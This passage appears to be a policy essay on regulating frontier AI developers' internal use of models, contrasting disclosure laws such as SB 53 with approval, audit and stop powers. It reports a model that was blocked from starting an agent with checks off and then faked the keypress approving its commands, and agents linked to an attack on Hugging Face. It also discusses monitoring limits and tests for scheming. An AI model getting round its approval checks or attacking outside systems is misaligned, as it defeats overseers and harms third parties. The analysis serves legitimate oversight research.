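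They decided to make companies produce the evidence, which was scarce at the time. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers scored an average of 31 percent for disclosing how they reduce risks. Published safety practices, outside research and incident reports would show governments where harm was occurring, so they could write better rules. Incident reports seemed an especially light burden, because a company would have to file one only when something went wrong.

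Bommasani and colleagues supported this approach with examples from other industries. Tobacco companies publicly cast doubt on whether smoking was harmful while their own research confirmed that it was. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming fairly accurately while the company described such forecasts as uncertain. AI developers likewise know more about their models than anyone else, though Bommasani and colleagues did not accuse them of the same conduct.

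These examples also show the limits of disclosure. Good independent studies of smoking existed by the 1950s, and the industry still confused the public. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that transparency is "often insufficient" for accountability and that someone independent has to verify what companies report.

They also warned against waiting too long. Researchers had pointed out security weaknesses in computer networks well before 1988, when a student's self-copying program got out of control and infected 5 to 10 percent of the machines on the internet within a day. Policymakers responded to the incident but didn't change the underlying design, and its flaws were entrenched by the time the internet became commercial. If AI is similar, the best time to write rules could pass while the state is still collecting reports.

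Bommasani and colleagues noted, in discussing internal use, that biosecurity rules cover laboratory research whether or not anything is released. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted this passage to explain why SB 53 needed confidential summaries of internal-use risk. The comparison supports a much stronger law than SB 53, since few people would want to regulate a pathogen laboratory mainly through quarterly summaries.

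In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues restated the evidence dilemma in their report for the Carnegie Endowment. By then, models had exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases, so some of the risks were no longer hypothetical. Ziosi and colleagues still defended SB 53 as a "critical first step" that would inform later policies. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both reports, so the second is not really independent support for the first.

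SB 53 fits this reasoning poorly on internal use. Reports can inform future laws only if lawmakers learn what is in them, and lawmakers may never see the confidential summaries. The earlier version of the bill, with its published risk assessments, fit the reasoning better.

### What developers wanted from the law

Anthropic published *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* in July 2025, two months before California passed SB 53. The company argued that agreed safety standards could take "months to years" to develop, and that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because testing methods go out of date within months. In the meantime, it proposed that the largest developers should publish a safety framework, certify that they follow it, and publish a summary of their tests when they deploy a model. Lying about compliance would be illegal. Anthropic expected these disclosures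 to help policymakers decide whether further regulation was needed.

Anthropic's proposed minimum standards did not include a report on internal use. The proposed safety framework would have covered the risk of a model acting on its own against human intentions, which includes some internal dangers, but the test summary would have been due only at deployment. SB 53 required more information about internal use than Anthropic had proposed, but the company still endorsed it.

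SB 53 required little change from Anthropic, which wrote in a letter to the Assembly committee that the law would formalise practices that it and many of its competitors already followed. The company also argued that without a law, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. That is also a good reason for the public to want the law, since companies can drop voluntary practices just as models become more dangerous. Anthropic later praised SB 53 for "preserving flexibility" in how developers implement their safety measures.

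OpenAI was more concerned with who would write the rules. In August 2025, it warned that a patchwork of state laws could slow innovation without improving safety (OpenAI, 2025). Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom to let companies satisfy state law by following federal or international frameworks. A company could take this position while supporting a strict federal licence, so the position is not an argument for disclosure over approval.

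By June 2026 OpenAI was proposing federal rules that went beyond disclosure. Under the plan, which Khan (2026) examines line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. The government would learn more about the model, but the developer would still decide whether to release it, because the center could not block the release and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline.

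Google's and Meta's views on SB 53 are less clear. Neither they nor OpenAI appeared on the committee's list of registered supporters and opponents, where Anthropic was the only leading developer. Google and Meta accepted outside audits under the White House accord in 2026, but that is little evidence of why the 2025 disclosure laws took the form they did.

### What safety groups asked for

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, criticised the common practice of concentrating safety tests just before release. A powerful AI model can endanger the public through theft, misuse or its own misbehaviour while it is still inside the company, and a test just before release comes too late to prevent that. Such timing works for a car or a toy because the main danger is to the customer.

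METR wanted companies to forecast their next models' capabilities, and to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also asked for better security and monitoring, and for companies to disclose how they would decide whether to build and use more powerful models. It did not ask for government approval, but its concern was about timing, and a licence required before internal use would address that as well as a report would. METR compared AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where developers must take strong security measures long before deployment.

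Stix and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, made five recommendations in April 2025:

1. Companies should test a model for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of its own goals, before using it internally.
2. They should decide in advance who may use the model and for what.
3. A dedicated team and a board should supervise internal use.
4. Selected staff and government agencies should receive a description of the model's abilities and safeguards before internal use starts.
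5. Companies and governments should plan together for emergencies.

Stix and colleagues addressed these measures to companies and said they took no position on where governments should intervene. They also suggested that companies share information about internal models in return for access to energy and help with security. SB 53 makes companies describe their own versions of several of the measures. It requires only part of the fourth, since the state gets a summary of internal risks but not necessarily before the model is in use.

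The advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. More than 50 organisations supported it, including labour unions, children's advocates and the University of California. The sponsors were still on the committee's list on 11 September 2025, after lawmakers had removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty by 90 percent, but the committee cautioned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. If the sponsors were still content with the bill, they presumably preferred a weaker law to another veto.

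Safety groups also had few people to fight for a stronger bill. Moses cites an estimate that only 15 people worked full-time on AI safety legislation in California as of November 2026, by which time the subject was much more prominent. Some critics suspect that the groups are too close to the industry. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as writing that several groups privately agreed with a statement attacking Anthropic but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed it. This is one person's account of private conversations a year after SB 53 passed, so it is weak evidence of why groups supported the bill.

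### The lack of an agreed standard

An agency cannot approve models consistently unless it knows what a model has to do to pass. Bommasani and colleagues called methods of evaluating AI "nascent and ad hoc". A year later, Khan found there was still no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, which are two of the main dangers of internal use. The dispute between METR and Anthropic over whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own warning threshold shows how hard these judgements are even for people with inside access.

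SB 1047 is the best counterexample, because it could have worked before anyone had agreed on a test. The bill would have banned uses that posed an "unreasonable" risk, and courts have long applied standards of reasonableness without a numerical threshold. The drawback is that companies would have been less sure of their obligations.

A company that starts using a model internally has already judged it safe enough, based on the same imperfect tests a regulator would use. If those tests are too unreliable for a regulator to approve a model, they are also a poor basis for the company's decision to use it.

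The lack of a common standard was a good reason not to write technical pass marks into law in 2025. It is a weaker reason to stay with disclosure, because frameworks that each company writes for itself may never become a common standard. Someone has to set one, and the Governor of California now recommends that the state do so.

### The lack of a capable agency

Khan says a government evaluator would need access to models, advanced testing methods and the kind of staff that developers employ, and that the US government has none of these yet. Compulsory evaluation would therefore constrain companies only as far as the agency could keep up with them. California gave its summaries to a disaster-response office, and the European AI Office has only a small evaluation unit. In October 2026, News From The States reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* that lawmakers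 were still learning what AI evaluators do.

But disclosure takes skill too, because somebody has to notice what a company left out of its summary. It can also be expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency would need billions of dollars over ten years to handle mandatory reports of cyber incidents. AI reporting would involve far fewer companies, but the government would still have to read the reports.

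Governments can also hire staff. New York will charge large developers for the cost of its new office, and someone who helped write the Carnegie report has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services. Khan points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government team might assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors would.

The shortage of skilled staff helps explain what California did in 2025. It could justify waiting a year or two while an agency recruits, but it could not justify leaving the agency understaffed and then denying it any powers on the grounds that it is too weak.

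### The lack of a clear starting point

Internal use has no launch date, and engineers keep changing a model after staff start using it, so an approval could soon be out of date. METR also argues that the risk of theft begins as soon as a model's weights exist, so an approval at the start of internal use would come too late to address it.

Still, legislators chose a starting point in both SB 1047 and New York's first RAISE Act. Companies choose starting points too, as Anthropic did when it tested Mythos Preview before opening it widely to staff. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a new federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act, under which government evaluators working inside the companies would test models before internal use as well as before release.

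The start of internal use is hard to identify, which is a sound objection to a single approval that lasts for the life of the model. But this does not favour disclosure, because a legislature could instead impose a continuous limit, such as a ban on unreasonable risk, which can be enforced without determining when internal use began. Disclosure also has the same problem, because SB 53 leaves companies to decide when internal use becomes extensive.

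### The cost of delay

Companies use their best models to build the next ones, so requiring approval for internal use could delay both a model and its successor. Altman raised a related concern in 2025 about competition with China. Even the quick government check of GPT-5.6 delayed its broad launch by 12 days.

However, developers sometimes impose delays on themselves, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face hack. A legislature could also limit delays from an approval requirement by setting a deadline, as OpenAI's federal plan does for evaluations before release.

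Concern about delay also doesn't explain all of the resistance to regulation. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected to SB 53's quarterly summaries, even though companies don't have to wait for the state to read them.

Delay is a good reason to exempt routine office work. For a model that can rewrite its successor's training code, the harm from delay has to be weighed against the danger, and either could be greater. Bommasani and colleagues cite a British review of climate policy which estimated that inaction would cost at least 5 percent of economic output a year and action about 1 percent, but nobody has a comparable estimate for internal AI use.

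### The fear of political abuse

An official who can stop a model can use that power against a company the government dislikes. The Commerce Department's unpublished order against two Anthropic models in June 2026 made that danger easier to imagine. Hashim and colleagues called the current executive branch "capricious" and thought relying on it to prevent a catastrophe was unwise. They still wanted governments to act, and had more confidence in state governments.

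California and New York had adopted the first disclosure laws before the June episode, so it could not have caused them. The department acted under existing government powers, so refusing to create a new power did not protect Anthropic. A law with published standards and court review might have protected it better. Anthropic drew roughly this conclusion when it asked for a fair statutory process.

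If governments have no such power, company executives decide alone. METR doubted that society would want "a few individuals" to decide in secret how to use extremely powerful AI. Approval also carries a danger that Khan raises about adaptive regulators in general. When an agency keeps revising its own standards, the companies that understand the technology best can influence it, so it might become too friendly to them as easily as too hostile.

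The fear of abuse therefore justifies time limits, published reasons and quick access to a judge, but it justifies relying on disclosure alone only if legislators believe these safeguards would fail.

### What could pass after the veto

The simplest explanation for SB 53 is that Wiener wanted a bill Newsom would sign. The bill therefore followed the recommendations of Newsom's own working group. In a letter, Anthropic welcomed it for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. Winshell reported that industry lobbying still weakened it further.

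New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. In both states, a majority of legislators voted for direct limits on internal use, but the governor blocked them. Stricter rules therefore had considerable political support, even though they did not become law.

California politics cannot explain the whole pattern. The main counterexample is the European Union, which adopted its AI Act several months before Newsom's veto and also did not require government approval. The missing standard and the lack of skilled staff probably explain more there.

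Disclosure was what could pass in 2025, but that is not evidence that it was the right policy, and the politics have since changed. Newsom's September 2026 order to state agencies revived even the "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). According to Hashim and colleagues, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the Legislature from January to put the resulting recommendations into effect.

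### Where the agreement ends

Some business groups thought even SB 53 asked for too much. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright, while the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. In a letter printed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, those three groups said quarterly summaries of internal-use risk were unnecessary and feared that criminals or foreign governments would obtain them. They also objected to fines of up to $1 million for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

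The security concern is reasonable, because a file describing the weaknesses of several companies' safeguards would be valuable to a spy. But the groups supported it with a passage from the California Report about taking care before disclosing specific vulnerabilities widely, which hardly applies to SB 53 because the law sends a confidential summary to one office. The groups also complained that small companies can build dangerous models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Addressing that complaint would have made the law broader.

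The table shows how far apart the main positions are.

| View of disclosure | Who has held it | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 already asks for too much | Business groups, 2025 | Fewer reports, and time to correct violations |
| Useful, along with more testing | OpenAI, 2026 | Compulsory federal evaluations that cannot block a release |
| A first step towards stronger powers | Anthropic and Newsom, 2026 | For Anthropic, a government power to block deployments that fail tests; for Newsom, state standards and emergency shutdowns |
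| Too weak to rely on | Moses, 2026 | Independent evaluators inside companies, and binding safety requirements |

None of these parties describes compulsory disclosure as a permanent solution. The Trump administration comes closest to being satisfied with current oversight, but it relies on the voluntary accord rather than compulsory disclosure.

A company can easily call disclosure a first step, so the measures it supports next are a better test of its sincerity. Anthropic proposed a power to block models in June 2026, though the draft bill that leaked in October was narrower than many safety advocates had hoped. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported OpenAI's change of direction in August 2026. In September, OpenAI endorsed California's two bills on AI auditors, but this did not commit it to much. Independent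 risk assessments are voluntary under one of the bills, SB 813, although Nair describes them as compulsory.

In Congress, the debate has moved on from disclosure. Hashim and colleagues compared three bills in early December 2026 that would all let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would go furthest on internal use. As well as testing models before staff use them, the government could limit how quickly a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of the draft's measures would not apply until 18 months after it became law. None of the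 three bills would override stronger state laws, although the original FRONTIER Act would have partly done so.

Safety advocates who want binding limits still have to decide what the limits should be. Moses considers targeted safety requirements one of the more popular options, but acknowledges there is no consensus on what slowing frontier development would involve in practice.

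## Whether disclosure without a power to stop leaves the risk unmanaged

Critics of the disclosure laws argue that an official could read about a serious danger inside an AI company and have no legal way to end it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Internal use of a model can cause serious harm before the company releases the model, or without any release.
2. The company decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable, and it benefits from going ahead.
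3. An authority that learns of the danger can't make the company stop.
4. If the company judges the risk wrongly, the law therefore does nothing to prevent the harm.

Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that under SB 53, a company that finds its own system poses a substantial catastrophic risk has "no requirement to mitigate that risk in any way". The group also quoted Governor Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough". *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that state AI laws generally impose duties to report, assess or disclose but give nobody the power to interrupt a system. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) argues that at most AI laboratories an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) calls for safeguards that cover "risky uses of advanced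 models behind closed doors" as well as releases.

The head of a leading developer now accepts much of this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) includes among his principles for federal legislation that the government should be able to block internal training and use, as well as releases, "if they present an unacceptable risk to the public". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) expects officials to face judgement calls that experts dispute, but would rather officials make them than trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

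### The developer as its own judge

Internal use can go wrong before a model is released, as it did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. In one case, the model tried to start a second agent with permission checks switched off, and Anthropic's software blocked it. The model then started the agent with the checks on and wrote a script that faked the keypress approving the agent's commands. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, and Anthropic considered the risk manageable. But the company acknowledged that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it gave them to staff. The claim that incidents like these could lead to mass casualties is still a forecast.

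Developers also have a growing incentive to remove the people who might notice such problems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) points out that once AI does most of the research, each remaining human step slows down everything else. It cites Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for a person.

By one estimate, people read at most one in a million of the transcripts that Anthropic's agents produce. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts each week, which is only one or two in every thousand, so the agents must produce 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of these. Most of the rest are surely harmless, and filtering them automatically is sensible. Still, when a company tells a regulator that its agents behave well, it relies largely on what other AI systems have flagged.

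The third step of the argument is right that California's Office of Emergency Services can't order a company to do anything about a model. But calling the risk "unmanaged" goes too far, because developers do test, monitor and sometimes withdraw their models. The more accurate complaint is that nobody outside the company has to agree that its precautions are good enough.

### Three gaps in the rules

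In January 2026, Kwon and Casper examined the European rules, the California and New York laws and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. They identified three gaps that could let internal use escape oversight and considered ways to close them.

| Gap | How internal use escapes | Possible remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear scope | A company describes a model's daily work as research, or never decides that its use has become "extensive" | Base the duties on what the model does, or on how much computing power the company spends running it | Regulators can't easily check what a model does, and computing power may be a poor guide to risk |
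| Fixed checks on changing systems | Engineers alter a model every day between reports, and the company treats each change as minor | Require a new assessment when a model gains certain abilities or takes on certain tasks, or require continuous logs | Companies might train models to pass the tests, and an agency needs experts to read the logs |
| Regulators who cannot see what exists | An authority can't ask for documents about a model it has never heard of | Require companies to submit their test data as well as summaries | The agency needs secure systems and skilled staff |

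A company's safeguards can change over time, as its models do. Suppose a company promises in its framework that an engineer will review every change to its training code. A year later, its agents produce twice as many changes but it has the same number of engineers. Each change gets half as much attention, yet the published promise is still true. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) recommends that companies track such drift, including changes in review quality, alarm thresholds and the number of exceptions to access rules. Current laws generally do not require companies to report these changes.

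A power to stop internal use would not close these gaps by itself. An official can't halt a model without knowing that it exists, or judge a danger from a summary that leaves out the evidence. Pistillo and colleagues' main case for disclosure is that governments can't use emergency orders, or any of the other proposals before them, without a clear and consistent view of how far companies have automated their research. This is a good answer to anyone who would replace disclosure with an emergency power, but most critics want the power in addition to better information.

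Kwon and Casper also mention a penalty that falls between reporting and a stop order. A government could bar a company from releasing new models until it showed that its internal use complied with the law. This would work well against a company that needed revenue from its next product, but it would do little about one that preferred to use its best model only internally.

### The timing of summaries

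Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, 42 days later. A small group of testers had it slightly earlier, so 42 days is a minimum. A regulator that relies on quarterly summaries could easily miss a period of that length.

Suppose a company must send the regulator a summary every 90 days and starts using a new model at a random point in that cycle. The next summary is equally likely to fall due at any time in the following 90 days. The chance that the regulator receives nothing during the 42 days before the public announcement is therefore (90 − 42) ÷ 90, or about 53 percent.

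The calculation assumes that the company files on the last permitted day, that it includes the new model in its first summary after use begins, and that the starting date is unrelated to the filing date. A company that wanted privacy could start using a model the day after it filed and have the full 90 days before its next summary was due. If a company moved to a six-month schedule, as California allows, the chance of hearing nothing would rise to 138/180, or 77 percent.

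The actual timing was slightly better, since a company that filed at the end of each calendar quarter would have owed California a summary on 31 March, a week before the announcement. But Anthropic's voluntary reporting shows the problem is real. The most capable model covered in its February 2026 risk report was Claude Opus 4.6, so readers would have learned nothing from it about the much stronger model that staff started using that month.

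Requiring notice within a set time of an event, such as the start of wide internal use, would remove most of this element of chance. Under the 14-day deadline that Delaney and colleagues propose, the regulator would have known about Mythos Preview at least 28 days before the public did. This rule would depend on the company recognising that the event had occurred, which a quarterly deadline does not, but a law could require both. An office with California's present powers would have had four more weeks to ask questions, but it could not have required the company to answer them.

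The gap between internal use and release may also grow. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects companies to spend less effort preparing their best models for customers, since building filters and product features doesn't help them with AI research. Once the gap reached 90 days, at least one quarterly summary would always fall due before release. That would help little if AI research had sped up so much that a model could help produce its successor in the meantime.

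### What restrains a company without a stop order

Defenders of disclosure can reply that companies face other pressures to act on a danger once they have found it.

California's penalty for false statements doesn't apply to a company that honestly reports a danger and carries on. Under ordinary negligence law, that company may still have to pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. Amodei wants to keep this liability alongside new regulation but doesn't think it is enough alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it isn't, because the incentives "do not line up". One reason is that a company can't pay out more than it owns, so once the damages exceed that, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra.

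Kwon and Casper note that a whistleblower has to recognise a problem, understand why it matters to a regulator and accept the risk to their career. Legal protection helps only with the career risk. The events before the Hugging Face attack suggest that recognising the problem can be the hardest part. According to a United Nations panel cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Employees do speak out about dangers they recognise. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The warning was public, but it did not oblige anyone to stop anything.

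Amodei describes how good practices can spread without any law. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety measure, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies often become more interested in it. This could improve practices that outsiders can see, but probably not a safeguard that appears only in a confidential summary. Investors may also push companies away from good practices. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A board with commitments on that scale would find it expensive to keep its best model idle.

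The export order against Anthropic shows that the US government can act quickly without a special AI law. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take down one of the models. Access returned in stages and was fully restored on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the weakness that worried officials. But the order did not stop American employees from using the models. Perez also surveyed forty AI laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained a binding requirement about stopping a system, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could restart.

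Disclosure may help lawmakers write better laws, but it can't protect anyone from a danger that arrives before those laws do. The events of summer 2026 led to stronger bills in Congress, but lawmakers learned about the events from the companies' public statements, Hugging Face and independent investigators. There is no public evidence that California's confidential summaries contributed anything. The summaries may still prove useful if the state draws on them when it writes its next law.

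### Evidence from other disclosure laws

Researchers have studied compulsory disclosure in other fields for decades, with mixed results. Drinking water is one of the more encouraging cases. In 1996 Congress required American water suppliers to produce yearly quality reports, and the larger suppliers had to mail theirs to customers. The economists Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003, comparing changes in violations of water standards at suppliers that had to mail the reports with changes at smaller ones that did not. They estimated that the mailing requirement reduced violations by 30 to 44 percent, and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

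The evidence from water suppliers supports disclosure, but mainly disclosure to the public. Suppliers already had to report violations to regulators, and then customers found out too. SB 53's summaries of internal use go only to the state. Water suppliers also had to meet legal limits on contaminants, so readers could tell good results from bad ones. There is no equivalent limit for an AI agent that edits training code.

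Restaurant hygiene is a less encouraging example. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display letter grades in 1998. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the change in hospital admissions there with the change in other parts of California, and estimated that the grades cut admissions for food-borne illness by about 20 percent. The result became a standard argument for disclosure, but in 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined it with more data and found no good evidence that the grades had reduced illness. They traced the apparent improvement to a salmonella outbreak that had raised southern California's figures before the grades were introduced.

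Disclosure can also encourage people to avoid whatever would look bad. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates low by turning away the sickest patients. An AI company under SB 53 could similarly skip a test it expected its model to fail.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) uses nutrition labels to illustrate how hard it is to enforce disclosure rules. Food inspectors can at least buy the product and test whether its label is correct, which AI regulators can't do with a model that has never left the company.

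None of these studies provides much evidence about catastrophes. Water violations and food poisoning happen often enough for researchers to count them before and after a law changes. A disaster from internal AI use might happen once or never, so a decade without one would not show that the reports were working. The research gives some support to publishing audit results and clear measurements, but very little to relying on confidential summaries.

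### Industries that require permission first

In several dangerous industries, US law requires permission before internal work begins. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors and has inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data. A laboratory can't keep the Ebola virus until it has registered with the federal government, which also screens the staff who will handle it. Certain experiments need separate approval, including some that make a pathogen resistant to drugs.

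Drug trials follow a milder rule. A company testing a new drug on people must send its plan to the Food and Drug Administration and wait 30 days before starting. The agency can stop a dangerous trial by objecting in that time, but a harmless one can go ahead even if the agency is slow to respond. If Anthropic had sent a similar notice when it had the first usable version of Mythos Preview, wide internal use would have started in late March instead of late February.

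Stix and colleagues examined the rules for seven kinds of hazardous research and development. They gave most weight to dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides because, like AI, these can cause irreversible harm that spreads quickly and widely. They found recurring requirements in these industries to assess risks, share safety information with selected people and restrict internal access. Their comparison supports regulating internal use, though not necessarily through a licence for every model.

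The comparison with dangerous pathogens is weakest on testing. Officials can list those pathogens by name, and a laboratory can confirm which one it has, but no accepted test separates a dangerous AI model from a safe one. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary commercial models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. A licence that depended on those tests could give false reassurance.

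Models also change much faster than most licensed hazards. A sample of Ebola in a freezer will be much the same next month, while engineers may have retrained an internal model several times by then. Requiring permission for every change would stop most work, but without that requirement the original permission would soon be out of date.

AI companies use their models for everything from training research to meeting notes, and requiring a licence for all of it would be excessive. Under a narrower approach, modelled on the rules for pathogens, a company would register its most capable models and need approval only for specified jobs, such as changing the code that trains a successor. Legislators would still have to define those jobs, and Amodei points out that using AI to improve AI ranges from making calculations on chips more efficient to designing a new model without human involvement.

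Trade secrets are a weaker objection to the comparison. Kwon and Casper note that banks, nuclear operators and drug companies give regulators confidential information under legal protection. Building such a system for AI would be expensive, but governments have built them for other industries.

### Four forms of oversight and three kinds of failure

The value of a power to stop depends on what has gone wrong. A company may honestly misjudge a model, hide what it knows, or face a danger that develops before any official can react. The table compares how four forms of oversight would work in each case.

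| | Honest mistake | Concealment | Harm faster than a regulator can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | An expert reader might notice, but the company can ignore the warning | Penalties and whistleblowers discourage it, but the authority can rarely detect it | Little protection |
| Disclosure with audit | A better chance of finding the mistake, but the company can still carry on | The best chance of detection | Can reveal weak controls before an accident |
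| Disclosure with emergency orders | The authority can act if it learns of the mistake and the danger is imminent | Little help unless someone reveals the danger | Useful only if the order arrives in time and the company can carry it out |
| Approval | A second opinion before use begins, possibly based on the same faulty tests | The company can mislead the authority or start without permission | Keeps unapproved models out of use, but does little once a model has approval |

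#### An honest mistake

Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview is a useful test case for approval. The company kept the model out of its coding tools while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments. They replayed a week of real requests from staff, looked for signs that the model was hiding abilities, and tried to persuade it to steal its own weights. The team found no evidence of consistent harmful goals and recommended going ahead.

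The check missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only after staff started using the model. Anthropic gave several reasons. The worst actions were rare, so finding them required very many transcripts. Its automated tests were poor at imitating long working sessions, and a small group of testers couldn't reproduce the variety of tasks that hundreds of employees would give the model. The short deadline also encouraged the team to focus on obvious failures.

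A regulator with a month instead of a day could have fixed some of these problems, but it might well have approved the model too. Approval would have worked better in stages, as in drug trials, where a few people receive a drug before many do. A company could let twenty engineers use a model under close monitoring, then give it to everyone else only after an independent reviewer had examined the logs.

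If disclosure had been the only requirement, Anthropic would have sent the state its mistaken conclusion in good faith. An auditor with access to the monitoring records could have found the incidents within weeks. An emergency order would have been irrelevant, because faked keypresses and similar misbehaviour fall far short of an imminent catastrophe.

#### Concealment

Audits are the most effective measure against concealment because auditors can compare a company's account with its records. A power to stop internal use adds little until someone discovers what the company has hidden. Approval has the same weakness, because a company willing to hide test results from an auditor could also leave them out of an application.

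Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a modest way to make concealment harder. Before each important decision, a company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether the decision could still be reversed. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary that names the decision-maker. A warning written down beforehand is much harder to deny than one that employees remember differently afterwards. A dishonest company could still falsify the record or leave a decision out, but more people would have to take part.

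#### Harm that moves quickly

OpenAI didn't trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face announced it. No official could have ordered OpenAI to stop an attack that the company didn't know it was carrying out. Even if an official had known, the order would have worked only if OpenAI could find and shut down every agent involved.

Perez offers some evidence that this problem is common. He had two language models from different laboratories independently classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm under rules fixed in advance, and kept 1,213. In roughly 80 percent of them, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, what was missing for AI agents was mostly the technical ability to stop them, not the legal authority. The language models may have misread some cases, and most internal incidents never become public. But the finding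 suggests that a law should require companies to prove they can shut their models down, whoever has the power to order it. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar point about authority inside companies, writing that a power to stop is "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it.

Some limits work without anyone having to recognise an emergency. Stock exchanges suspend trading when prices fall by a preset amount. Amodei proposes a similar limit for AI research. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version.

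Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. These are uncertain forecasts from a model, and Lifland considers even the longer wait too short.

A waiting period would also make disclosure more useful, because officials who read the quarterly summary would have a better chance to object before the most worrying use began, provided the law gave their objection some force. With a 90-day wait, at least one summary would always fall due before the new model could be used for this kind of research. With a 60-day wait, that would happen about two-thirds of the time, and with a 14-day wait, only about 16 percent of the time.

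Patel would go further and let a company use a model to build its successor only after the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. He argues that if a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough to release a model, it shouldn't trust the model to create a more powerful one. This is persuasive about a model that might deceive its developer, but less so about misuse, because a company can vet its staff but not the public. His rule also has a gap, because in his own example releasing the restricted Claude Fable would permit internal research with Claude Mythos. Outsiders would then spend the 90 days testing a version with more safeguards than the one doing the research.
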